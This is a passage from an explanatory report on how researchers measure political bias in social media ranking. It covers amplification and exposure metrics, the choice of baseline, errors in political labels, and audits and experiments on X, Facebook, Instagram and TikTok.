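The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero when nobody in the chronological group saw the posts. If a party's tweets reach 12,000 of 40,000 people in the ranked group and 2,000 of 10,000 in the chronological group, the amplification is almost exactly 50%.

Reach here is the number of different people who saw at least one of the tweets that day, so a party's amplification can differ from that of its members when their audiences overlap. In the following invented example, the two groups of users are the same size and each party has two politicians.

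| | Chronological reach | Ranked reach | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four politicians | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Party A as a whole | 100 (both reach the same people) | 400 (no overlap) | +300% |
| Party B as a whole | 200 (no overlap) | 200 (both reach the same people) | 0% |

The ranking treats all four politicians alike, but it quadruples Party A's audience and leaves Party B's unchanged. Huszár and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which they detected differences between parties but not between individual politicians. The party figure is better for judging how many voters hear from a party at all, and the individual figure for judging whether a politician loses reach because of their party.

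Counting views instead of people can also reverse a result. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Accounts without a clear political leaning reached more people in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one but appeared fewer times in total.

Another choice is between a ratio and a difference. An account that goes from one reader to three has an amplification of 200%, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500 has only 50%, although it gained 500 readers. For individual accounts, Milli and colleagues subtracted each account's appearances in one feed from its appearances in the other, which makes large accounts stand out.

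Even a randomised experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the ranking, because people with the chronological feed still see what their friends repost from the ranked one. This makes the two groups more alike, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect. Outsiders have no such control group, but they can compare two feeds of the same account. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) compared feeds this way for 1,120 X accounts run by AI agents.

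In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that a measure of amplification should capture how distribution changes when the algorithm changes but people's behaviour stays the same. They note, however, that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt, so a measurement made in the first week may differ from one made half a year later. They want every measure to state the period it covers.

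### Exposure

Amplification counts a post as seen wherever it appears in the feed. Exposure measures give more weight to positions near the top, where people look most. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates this with a website that sorts six applicants for a software job by relevance, which is the share of employers who would find an applicant suitable. Each position has a weight of 1 / log₂(1 + position), a standard formula in research on search engines.

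| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Weight of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's average exposure is 0.39. The women are on average 4% less relevant than the men but get 45% less exposure. Sorting keeps only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 gets the same place as a lead of 0.5.

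Singh and Joachims offer three standards for judging such a gap. One requires both groups to have the same average exposure. Another requires exposure in proportion to relevance, and we can test it by dividing each group's exposure by its average relevance:

(0.71 / 0.79) / (0.39 / 0.76) ≈ 1.75

A value of 1 would be fair by this standard. Here, the men get about 75% more exposure than the women for the same relevance. The last standard applies the same test to clicks, because being visible doesn't help an applicant if no employer opens their profile.

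A website can meet any of these standards on average by showing applicants in different orders to different employers. In a nearly identical version of the example, equal exposure made the ranking only 0.4% less useful to employers. But equal exposure doesn't depend on how relevant the applicants are. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would still give them half the attention, and roughly every second applicant on the list would be unsuitable.

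The position weights are also an assumption. The four posts in the earlier search example have a bias of 0.5 if all positions count equally, 0.61 with Singh and Joachims's weights and 0.71 with running averages. Researchers can measure how often people look at each position instead of assuming it, but attention doesn't depend only on position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts. In a feed, a video in fifth place may well get more attention than a line of text in second.

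### Why the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a reader follows ten accounts that support a Green party and ten that support a Purple party. The Green accounts post four times as often, so they wrote 80 of the latest 100 posts. The platform picks 1,700 candidate posts, including some from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and 60% of these are Green. It then shows the reader 100 of the candidates, 60 Green and 40 Purple.

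| Baseline | Green share of the baseline | Amplification of Green | Amplification of Purple | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 80% | −25% | +100% | Favours Purple |
| Equal share for each account | 50% | +20% | −20% | Favours Green |
| Candidate pool | 60% | 0% | 0% | Neutral |

All three calculations are correct. Green would gain if the platform switched to newest-first, yet a Green account already gets more space than a Purple one, and the scoring stage doesn't change the balance. A Purple politician and a Green politician could each accuse the platform of bias by quoting a true figure from this table.

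The chronological feed is the most popular baseline because it's simple and familiar, but it favors accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by making each followed account's visibility proportional to how much it posts. If an account starts posting everything twice and the ranked feed ignores the copies, its appearances in the baseline double, so an amplification of +100% falls to 0%, even though the ranked feed shows the account as often as before. Milli and colleagues found that news outlets lost the most from Twitter's ranking, and they think the likely reason is that outlets post more often than ordinary people.

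Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, add that a chronological feed has no defence against spam, and that a chronological list of every new video would be useless on YouTube, where people don't mainly watch the accounts they follow. A company could instead compare its ranking with a standard textbook algorithm or with the ranking's previous version, but Stray, Thorburn and Bengani don't consider any of these options neutral.

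Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023) that a chronological feed depends on whom people follow, and that people find many of those accounts through the platform's own recommendations. A chronological feed used as a baseline therefore already includes the effects of past favouritism.

They demonstrated this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. The algorithm gave a few accounts an undeserved boost, and users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, the researchers compared the algorithm with a chronological feed. When the boost had been constant, they measured no amplification, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they dominated the chronological feed too. If the algorithm had not boosted these accounts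 in the past, a large boost would have shown up as about four times the baseline reach. When a strong past boost had become weak, the favoured accounts even appeared to be at a disadvantage.

Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the error on a real platform could be much larger or smaller. Still, the simulation shows that finding zero amplification against a chronological feed doesn't rule out bias on a platform that has been ranking posts for years.

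Using the candidate pool as the baseline avoids rewarding frequent posting, but the platform has already selected the pool, so the calculation misses any favouritism in that selection. This may have happened in the Green and Purple example. Outsiders also rarely see the pool. Kulshrestha and colleagues could estimate input bias because Twitter at the time let researchers collect the tweets containing a given search term.

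Measuring bias against equal shares requires no data about the pool of available articles, which is partly why Gezici and colleagues chose that standard. Labelling every article would have cost too much. They also studied only controversial questions, many of which have no settled scientific answer. A 50:50 split would be a poor ideal for a question that does have one, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Uneven supply can also be a problem, even if the posts are of equal quality. If one party writes nine in ten of the posts on a subject, equal shares require the platform to show each of the other party's posts nine times as often as each of the first party's, on average.

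Another option is to compare what different users see. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used sock-puppet accounts on X, which are accounts that researchers create and run to see what the platform shows them. It compared the timelines of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts with those of politically balanced ones. This works well for measuring how far a feed adapts to its user's politics. But if X showed everyone extra posts from one party, the balanced accounts would receive them too, and the comparison would miss much of the tilt.

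The best baseline depends on the accusation. If critics claim that a particular weight biases the ranking, they need to compare the system with one that differs only in that weight, and usually only the company can run that test. For plainly harmful posts, Lum and Lazovich would drop the baseline and count how many people see them. For differences between groups, they suggest measuring how unequally the platform distributes exposure. They also suggest checking separately whether readers are satisfied, so that a platform can't score well by showing everyone dull posts.

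### Errors in political labels

All these measures require each post to be assigned to a side, and there are usually far too many posts for people to label by hand. Kulshrestha and colleagues used software to infer each author's politics from the accounts the author followed. It correctly classified 98% of Republican senators but only 86% of Democratic ones. Of the ordinary users whom human raters considered neutral, it labelled 36% as Democrats and 18% as Republicans. The test included only 200 ordinary users, so these rates are rough, but they would give a list of posts by neutral authors alone a bias score of about +0.18.

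Subtracting input bias from output bias removes this error only if neutral authors make up the same share of the results as of the pool. Suppose the parties are balanced in both, but neutral authors make up 40% of the pool and 80% of the results. With the same error rates and equal weight for every post, the pool would score about +0.07 and the results about +0.14. The difference of about +0.07 would lead an auditor to report that the ranking favoured Democrats, when it had only favoured neutral authors.

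An author's politics may also be a poor guide to the politics of a particular post. When people rated 881 tweets without seeing who had written them, most of the tweets they judged strongly partisan came from authors on the same side. The author's inferred leaning was little or no guide to mildly partisan tweets. If a ranking is scored by authors' leanings, a Democrat's post giving the time of a debate adds as much to the Democratic score as a Democrat's attack on Donald Trump.

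Efstratiou and colleagues labelled an account only if the people in their sample who followed it leaned clearly to one side. This left about 90% of accounts "neutral", a group that mixes real moderates with accounts that had too few followers in the sample to classify. The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter and looser cut-offs, a sensible check for any audit that relies on such labels, and got consistent results.

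Experts disagree about labels too. Huszár and colleagues used ratings of news outlets from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, after others at Twitter objected to relying on only one. The two mostly agreed about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes tended to place left-wing outlets closer to the centre than AllSides did. The choice of ratings changed which groups of outlets seemed to gain most from the algorithm.

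Language models can now label posts cheaply, but their errors may also favour one side. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on tweets about abortion. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets "against", while two of the models gave that label to 43.9% and the third to only 27.9%. The models labelled many of the remaining tweets as taking no position. Stronger models may well do better, but with this kind of error, collecting more tweets makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

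A better remedy is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the model. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method on 8,296 news articles, scored 0 for left, 0.5 for centre and 1 for right. The true average was 0.52, a slight lean to the right. The method needed 1,032 human labels to narrow its estimate to a range 0.06 wide, while a rival method needed 1,342. A range of that width centred on 0.52 still includes 0.50, so even a thousand human labels might not be enough to tell which way the articles lean.

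### Exposure is not opinion

Bias in what people see doesn't necessarily change what they think. Twitter counted a tweet as seen once half of it had been on screen for half a second, which is hardly enough time to read it or be persuaded by it.

The direction of any effect on voters is also uncertain. In Kulshrestha and colleagues' data, the results for Donald Trump leaned Democratic (0.29), but the printed sample of Democrats' tweets mostly mocked or criticised him. The score reflects Democrats' large share of the results. It doesn't measure whether an undecided voter would find these tweets convincing or unfair.

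Experiments on persuasion have had mixed results. Kulshrestha and colleagues cite a study by Epstein and Robertson in which biased search results shifted people's voting preferences by 20% or more. The participants didn't know the candidates and were searching to form an opinion, so they were probably unusually easy to influence. Li and Gao cite a Facebook experiment, published by Nyhan and colleagues in 2023, in which reducing the number of posts from like-minded sources didn't measurably change people's attitudes, but those people had known their own politics for years. A ranking may therefore influence voters more in a local election with unfamiliar candidates than in one between two famous politicians.

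Unequal exposure can be unfair even when it changes no reader's mind. The women in Singh and Joachims's example lose interviews because fewer employers see their names, whatever employers think of women in general. A journalist or shop owner whose posts rank lower loses readers or customers, and this loss is much easier to measure than a change in anyone's politics.

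## What audits have found and why they disagree

Most audits of X have found that its ranked feed gives extra reach to the political right. An American advocacy group has reported the opposite, and a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one did not change people's political attitudes. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers collect evidence. Researchers who study a system's outputs rather than its code have four main methods.

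| Method | What researchers collect | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Public figures such as views, likes and follower counts | Covers many posts over long periods | Mixes the effect of the ranking with the behaviour of authors and readers |
| Sock-puppet accounts | The feeds of accounts that researchers run | The accounts differ only in ways the researchers choose | The accounts don't behave like real people |
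| Captured or donated feeds | What real users see, often recorded by a browser extension | Includes real personalisation | Small samples of volunteers |
| Randomised experiments | The feeds, behaviour or opinions of people whom researchers assign to different feeds at random | Shows what the ranked feed causes | Tests the ranked feed as a whole, not its parts |

### What public counts can show

Scraping means automatically collecting posts and the figures displayed with them. The Washington Post's *On Elon Musk’s X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear* analysed about 150,000 tweets posted since July 2023 by 100 congressional accounts, 50 from each party. According to Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers at Australian universities, the newspaper found that Republicans' tweets were far more likely than Democrats' to go viral and received billions more views.

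A ranking that favoured Republicans would produce this result, but so would Republicans having more followers, posting more often or writing tweets that people were keener to share. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) raises the same problem for German parties. It notes that sensational and misleading posts tend to attract more views, so a party can increase its visibility by writing more of them.

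Likes are even harder to interpret than views. A post may get 1,000 likes because X showed it to 100,000 people, or because it appealed strongly to the 10,000 people who saw it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell these cases apart in their data on politicians' posts, because Twitter did not publish view counts at the time.

Graham and Andrejevic looked for a sudden change instead. They compared Elon Musk's account with other prominent accounts before and after 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the rise in views for the other accounts from the rise for Musk's:

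extra gain = (Musk's views after − Musk's views before) − (others' views after − others' views before)

Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* reports that Musk gained about 6.4 million more views than the other accounts did. Subtracting their gain from his removes anything that added the same number of views to every account. But Musk already averaged about 4.43 million more views than the others, so if everyone's views had doubled, the formula would still have given him an extra gain of 4.43 million.

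A gunman also shot at Trump on 13 July, so people may suddenly have become more interested in what Musk wrote about him. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the comparison covered only ten accounts. Graham and Andrejevic themselves say that nobody outside X can know for sure whether a change to its ranking caused the rise.

### Twitter's own experiment

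Huszár and colleagues had much stronger evidence from randomly chosen users that Twitter had kept on the chronological feed, including nearly two million daily active accounts. The researchers identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries and measured how many people in each country saw tweets from these accounts between 1 April and 15 August 2020.

The ranked feed increased the reach of every major party and more than tripled the reach of some. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than the largest mainstream party of the left. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where the feed amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour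 by 112%.

Huszár and colleagues checked several explanations for the pattern. One was that prime ministers and other members of the government attract unusual attention, but leaving out top officials made little difference. Being in power did not explain the pattern either, since it appeared for the Conservatives both in the United Kingdom, where they governed, and in Canada, where they were in opposition.

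Extreme parties, such as Vox in Spain, the National Rally in France, and both Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, generally gained less from Twitter's ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This is consistent with the finding that the ranking favoured angry tweets, because politicians from moderate parties can write angry tweets too.

The study also covered tweets that linked to about six million news articles. By AllSides' ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and those on the right gained slightly more than those on the left. Gains varied widely within these groups. Fox News and the New York Post gained more than other outlets with the same rating, while Breitbart gained less.

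Huszár and colleagues could not explain the right's advantage. They suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, but they did not test this. One result counts against a simple form of explicit bias, in which engineers multiply the score of every right-wing politician. Individual politicians on the right should then have gained more than those on the left, but the researchers found no such association. Amplification varied so much within parties, from below zero to 400%, that they could have missed a small multiplier, but they would probably have detected a large one.

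The ranking also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used comparisons between the two groups to improve it. The figures therefore describe only the versions Twitter was running in the spring and summer of 2020.

### Seven weeks on X

Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw but not how it affected them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured both without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them either the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

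The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred of these people and used a language model, Llama 3, to label the posts.

| Share of posts in the feed | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

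Gauthier and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for differences between users, the ranked feed increased conservative posts by about 20% and liberal posts by about 3%. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants used X's default ranked feed, and the rest used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one in which some users of the chronological feed turned ranking on and another in which some users of the ranked feed turned it off. The study compared each group with similar users who kept their old setting.

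| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranking on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

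All four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The individual estimates are imprecise. The effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points. A combined index of all the policy and current-events questions, which reduces the risk of picking out chance results, moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this change, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison.

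Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. These attitudes may be too firmly held to change in seven weeks, whereas opinions about a current event are easier to influence.

Switching the ranking off had no effect, and a small sample can't explain this, since three times as many people took part in that experiment as in the other. Gauthier and colleagues think it had no effect because people keep following the accounts they discover through the ranking. If a user follows five conservative activists she found in the ranked feed, their posts will still be there when she switches to the chronological feed.

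The data fit this explanation. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher (about 60%) than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. This comparison covers fewer people than the survey because it required participants to install a browser extension.

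Another possible explanation is that the people who had switched to the chronological feed before the experiment may have reacted unusually strongly to the ranking. They had to look for the setting, and they were older and better educated on average than those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

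### No change on Facebook and Instagram

In the best-known experiment of this kind, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Gauthier and colleagues report that the switch changed the political content users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

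This result is compatible with the experiment on X, because Guess and colleagues switched the ranking off, and switching it off had no effect on attitudes on X either. If people had spent years following accounts that Facebook's ranking recommended, those accounts would have stayed in their feeds during the three months without the ranking. The Facebook experiment therefore can't rule out that the ranking had influenced people earlier.

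Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook and so stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. Those who left in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced the reported vote for Trump, although the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation, but leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their time, so the experiments don't isolate the role of followed accounts.

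Milli and colleagues raise another limit. The experiment could not detect any influence that Facebook's ranking has on users by changing what authors write.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues also objected that Meta had changed its ranking while the study was running. The study therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranking that may have differed from the usual one.

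Suppose the ranked feed normally shows each user ten posts a week from unreliable sites, and the chronological feed shows eight. Switching users to the chronological feed then reduces such posts by two. If the company temporarily adjusts the ranking so that it shows only six, the same switch increases them by two. Both experiments would be correct, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the ranking spreads misinformation.

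The criticism weakens any claim that Facebook's usual ranking has no effect on attitudes. The result still holds for the ranking Meta was using at the time, because the criticism doesn't undermine the random assignment. The same problem can affect any study of a live platform, and Gauthier and colleagues admit that X could have changed its algorithm during their experiment without their knowledge.

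### Accounts run by researchers

Researchers who can't assign real people to feeds can create their own accounts. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the presidential election, and collected almost ten million tweets. They divided the accounts into four groups of thirty. One group followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, another followed their right-leaning counterparts, a third followed a balanced selection and the fourth followed nobody.

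The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommends when it knows very little about a user. Among the 20 accounts that X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. Accounts that followed both sides got a roughly even mix.

The default feed clearly leaned right, but it is less clear that the algorithm favoured the right. If the most popular political accounts on X were right-leaning at the time, a system that recommended popular accounts to new users would lean right without any rule about politics. Ye and colleagues compared the two sides with each other, not with the posts available. X also required them to select some interests for each account, which they chose at random.

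The partisan accounts on both sides soon received mostly like-minded recommendations, slightly more so on the left. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, an earlier experiment by Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), found a less symmetrical pattern. Its bots all behaved the same way but started by following different news sources. Those that started with a right-leaning source kept seeing conservative content, while those that started with a left-leaning source drifted towards the centre.

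Whom a user follows matters less on TikTok, because the For You feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, created new accounts every week from the end of April 2024 until the election. Most of the accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers completed 323 runs and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos that had transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

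On TikTok, accounts that had watched Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts that had watched Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, mostly because TikTok showed them attacks on Democrats. These attacks made up 14.2% of their recommendations, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of the Republican accounts' recommendations. Both groups rarely saw praise of the other party, and at about the same rate.

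Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the gap. They built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The real gap was considerably larger than these models predicted, so popularity alone doesn't explain it. But public metrics leave out much of the data a platform has, including how long each person watched. The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether the cause was a rule in the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else. Their earlier audit of YouTube found a skew to the left, according to *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, so their method doesn't always find a skew to the right.

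Results from sock-puppet accounts also depend on how researchers train the accounts. In April 2025, Yan and Wu first had accounts passively watch partisan videos, much as Ibrahim and colleagues had done, but the accounts' feeds did not become noticeably political (*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, 2026). They then had the accounts search for partisan channels before watching them, and 17 of 20 accounts passed a check that TikTok had detected their political leanings. Without this check, Yan and Wu might have concluded that TikTok doesn't personalise political content, when it had only failed to detect the accounts' leanings.

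With these accounts, they found that TikTok showed people of different politics nearly the same comments under a video but sometimes in a different order. The order differed greatly for a quarter of the videos. An audit that recorded only which comments appeared would have missed this.

### The claim that X favours the left

In August 2025 NewsBusters, a website of the conservative Media Research Center, reported that X was still boosting Democrats in Congress at the expense of Republicans. In *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, Schneider (2025) held Musk responsible and rejected blaming his predecessor, Jack Dorsey, or the programmers who stayed after Musk bought the company. The Washington Post's view counts for members of Congress had suggested an advantage for Republicans.

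Related studies by the centre explain how it reaches such verdicts. In 2024 it asked Grok, X's chatbot, how X's algorithm scores members of Congress. According to Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance*, Grok gave four weighted measures: mass appeal (38%), reputation (30%), toxicity (21%) and the ability to keep followers (11%). Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* previewed the results, which ranked the Democrat Maxine Waters as the least toxic member of the House.

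Media Research Center's *X includes zero right-leaning media outlets* (2025), which appeared a month after the NewsBusters article, describes the procedure in more detail. Researchers wrote a program that asked Grok to rate news outlets from 0 to 100 on each measure. They ran it on three days, averaged the answers and combined the averages using weights that Grok had also supplied.

| | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
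|---|---|---|
| Mass appeal | 83 | 74 |
| Reputation | 82 | 69 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 15 | 29 |
| Follower retention | 82 | 71 |
| Overall "visibility" | 83 | 72 |

The weights from 2024 reproduce the overall scores if toxicity counts in reverse. For the left-leaning outlets, 0.38 × 83 + 0.30 × 82 + 0.21 × 85 + 0.11 × 82 is about 83. Every number in this calculation came from a chatbot. The centre did not count how many people saw the outlets' posts, and it does not describe checking Grok's ratings against X's internal data.

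Grok appears to have estimated the reputation scores. Six right-leaning outlets, including The Epoch Times and The Post Millennial, scored exactly 60, which is unlikely if the numbers came from a database of measurements but common when someone guesses in round figures. Asking on three different days shows whether Grok's answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

The same report accuses Grok of left-wing bias. The researchers asked it three political questions and found that it relied heavily on left-leaning sources. If they are right, Grok's negative assessments of conservative outlets may come from those sources rather than from X's ranking.

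The centre's suspicion has some basis. Twitter's published code contained a reputation score for accounts, called Tweepcred, which Musk promised in 2023 to delete. A low score could have reduced the reach of some conservative outlets, but to show that it did, the centre would need the scores themselves or measurements of reach. Its studies are evidence of how Grok talks about politicians and media, and they give no reason to doubt the audits that measured feeds.

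### Baselines, samples and dates

Some audits appear to disagree only because they use different baselines. Tech Policy Press' *What are the politics of a platform* describes a study of 900 people's Twitter feeds, in which the news leaned slightly left both before Musk bought the company and six months afterwards. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment also saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, but the ranking boosted conservative posts much more than liberal ones.

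Both descriptions of X can be true because they use different baselines. The experiment included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and people mostly follow accounts they agree with, so these feeds lean left compared with an equal split. The ranking still moves them to the right compared with the chronological feed.

The mix of participants can also distort a measurement of the ranking itself. Suppose a platform gives every user ten extra posts a day from their own side. In a sample of 46 Democrats and 21 Republicans, an auditor would count 460 extra left-wing posts a day and 210 extra right-wing ones, and might report a bias to the left. In a balanced sample, the two counts would be equal. Because 77% of their participants leaned left, Efstratiou and colleagues matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one before comparing feeds.

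This kind of personalisation does occur on X. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, collected feeds from volunteers and found that Twitter's ranking gave far-left participants 22% more tweets from far-left accounts they followed. Only 51 participants were far-left, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

Audits also go out of date. Ye and colleagues found that X's recommendations reinforced users' politics and suspect that the algorithm had changed since several earlier studies, which had found the recommendations more centrist. X has since cut the weight on replies, which by August 2026 was less than half its 2023 value. A tilt that depended on replies in 2023 may therefore be much weaker now, or a different tilt may have replaced it.

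Old measurements have also become harder to repeat. The study of 900 feeds ended in April 2023 because Twitter cut off the access the researchers had been using. Outsiders have no access to an equivalent of Twitter's own control group for X's present ranking.

### Users' choices

Platforms often reply to audits that users choose whom to follow and what to click, and there is good evidence that these choices matter. Efstratiou and colleagues found that people of the same party had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones. A feed based only on users' own choices would therefore have separated Democrats and Republicans more than Twitter's ranking did. They also describe an experiment in which sock-puppet accounts that ignored Twitter's suggestions about whom to follow built more uniform networks than accounts that accepted them.

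Researchers have tried to separate the influence of users' choices from that of the platform's recommendations by using pairs of bots. One bot copies the behaviour of a real user, and the other starts the same way but then follows the recommendations. If both end up with equally partisan videos, the user's choices explain the result. One such experiment on YouTube found that the recommendations tended to move partisan users towards the centre.

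But choices also depend on what the platform has shown people before. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, everyone could follow whomever they liked, yet those who switched the ranking on followed more conservative accounts. Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, the ranking must have caused this difference, unless it arose by chance. A platform therefore can't assume that the accounts people follow today purely reflect their own preferences.

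Users also shape the ranking, because it has nothing to learn from until they act. Yan and Wu cite an analysis of data donated by 347 TikTok users, which found that following accounts and liking videos quickly narrowed what people saw. Because users and the ranking influence each other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a feed is due to each. Researchers can instead test how the feed would change if the same user had a different ranking. This is also the question that matters for implicit bias, because designers control only the ranking.

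### What outputs reveal about cause and intent

An experiment with random assignment can establish that a ranked feed as a whole causes a tilt. It can't establish which part of the system is responsible. Imagine three platforms on which the ranking gives right-wing accounts 20% more reach than a chronological feed would:

- On one platform, engineers secretly multiply the scores of right-wing accounts.
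- On another, a high weight on replies favours provocative posts, and right-wing accounts happen to write more of them.
- On the last, the company boosts paying accounts, and more of these are right-wing.

An audit that measures only reach will find a 20% political tilt on all three platforms, even though the tilt is explicit on the platform with the secret multiplier and implicit on the other two.

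Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by comparing accounts that behave alike. Efstratiou and colleagues did this with feeds from February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than left-leaning ones, whichever party the reader supported. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it.

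This is evidence against a multiplier for right-wing accounts at that time, but not evidence that the ranking was fair. If Twitter's objective rewarded agitating posts and right-leaning accounts wrote more of them, the objective still produced a political tilt, which is a case of implicit algorithmic bias. The role of Musk's attention is harder to interpret. His account reached 94 of the 376 matched participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. People may have engaged with him a lot, or staff may have boosted his account on purpose. If staff did boost it, part of the advantage of the accounts he reposted would follow from an explicit choice.

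Musk's motives can't explain the tilt that Huszár and colleagues measured in 2020, because he bought Twitter more than two years later. The tilt in 2023 was similar, so it's plausible that both came from the way the system rewards engagement, but they could have had different causes.

Audits can also mislead in the other direction, when a gap that researchers cannot explain with the data they have looks deliberate. On TikTok, public engagement figures did not explain the skew towards Republican content. A ranking that relied on viewing time could produce the same skew if people watched attacks on Democrats for longer than other videos, so the unexplained gap does not show that anyone at the company wanted it. Only TikTok has the data to check whether viewing time was the cause.

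## What published code and legal access reveal

Source code can show whether a feed favors right-wing accounts because of a secret multiplier or as a side effect of the weight given to replies. The two can look identical in the feed itself, and researchers rarely see the code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code directly. Their own audit covers the code that X released in September 2025.

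### Working backwards from the timeline

The release runs to about 615,000 lines and omits settings that X keeps elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer began with a list of components that X had described as new or in use, such as Grok and the paid checkmark. They then traced each decision in the code that assembles the finished timeline back to the components and data behind it. Some of these trails ended inside the release, but when one led to something the release didn't contain, they recorded it as a "dead-end".

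They also checked whether the timeline could still reach each component. The published code still contains three pipelines from 2023 that the 2025 timeline doesn't use. These pipelines refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code no longer defines, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped this check might have accused X of hiding a filter against its rivals. The check can't rule out that X runs different code from what it published.

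Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components by how much an outsider can learn about them.

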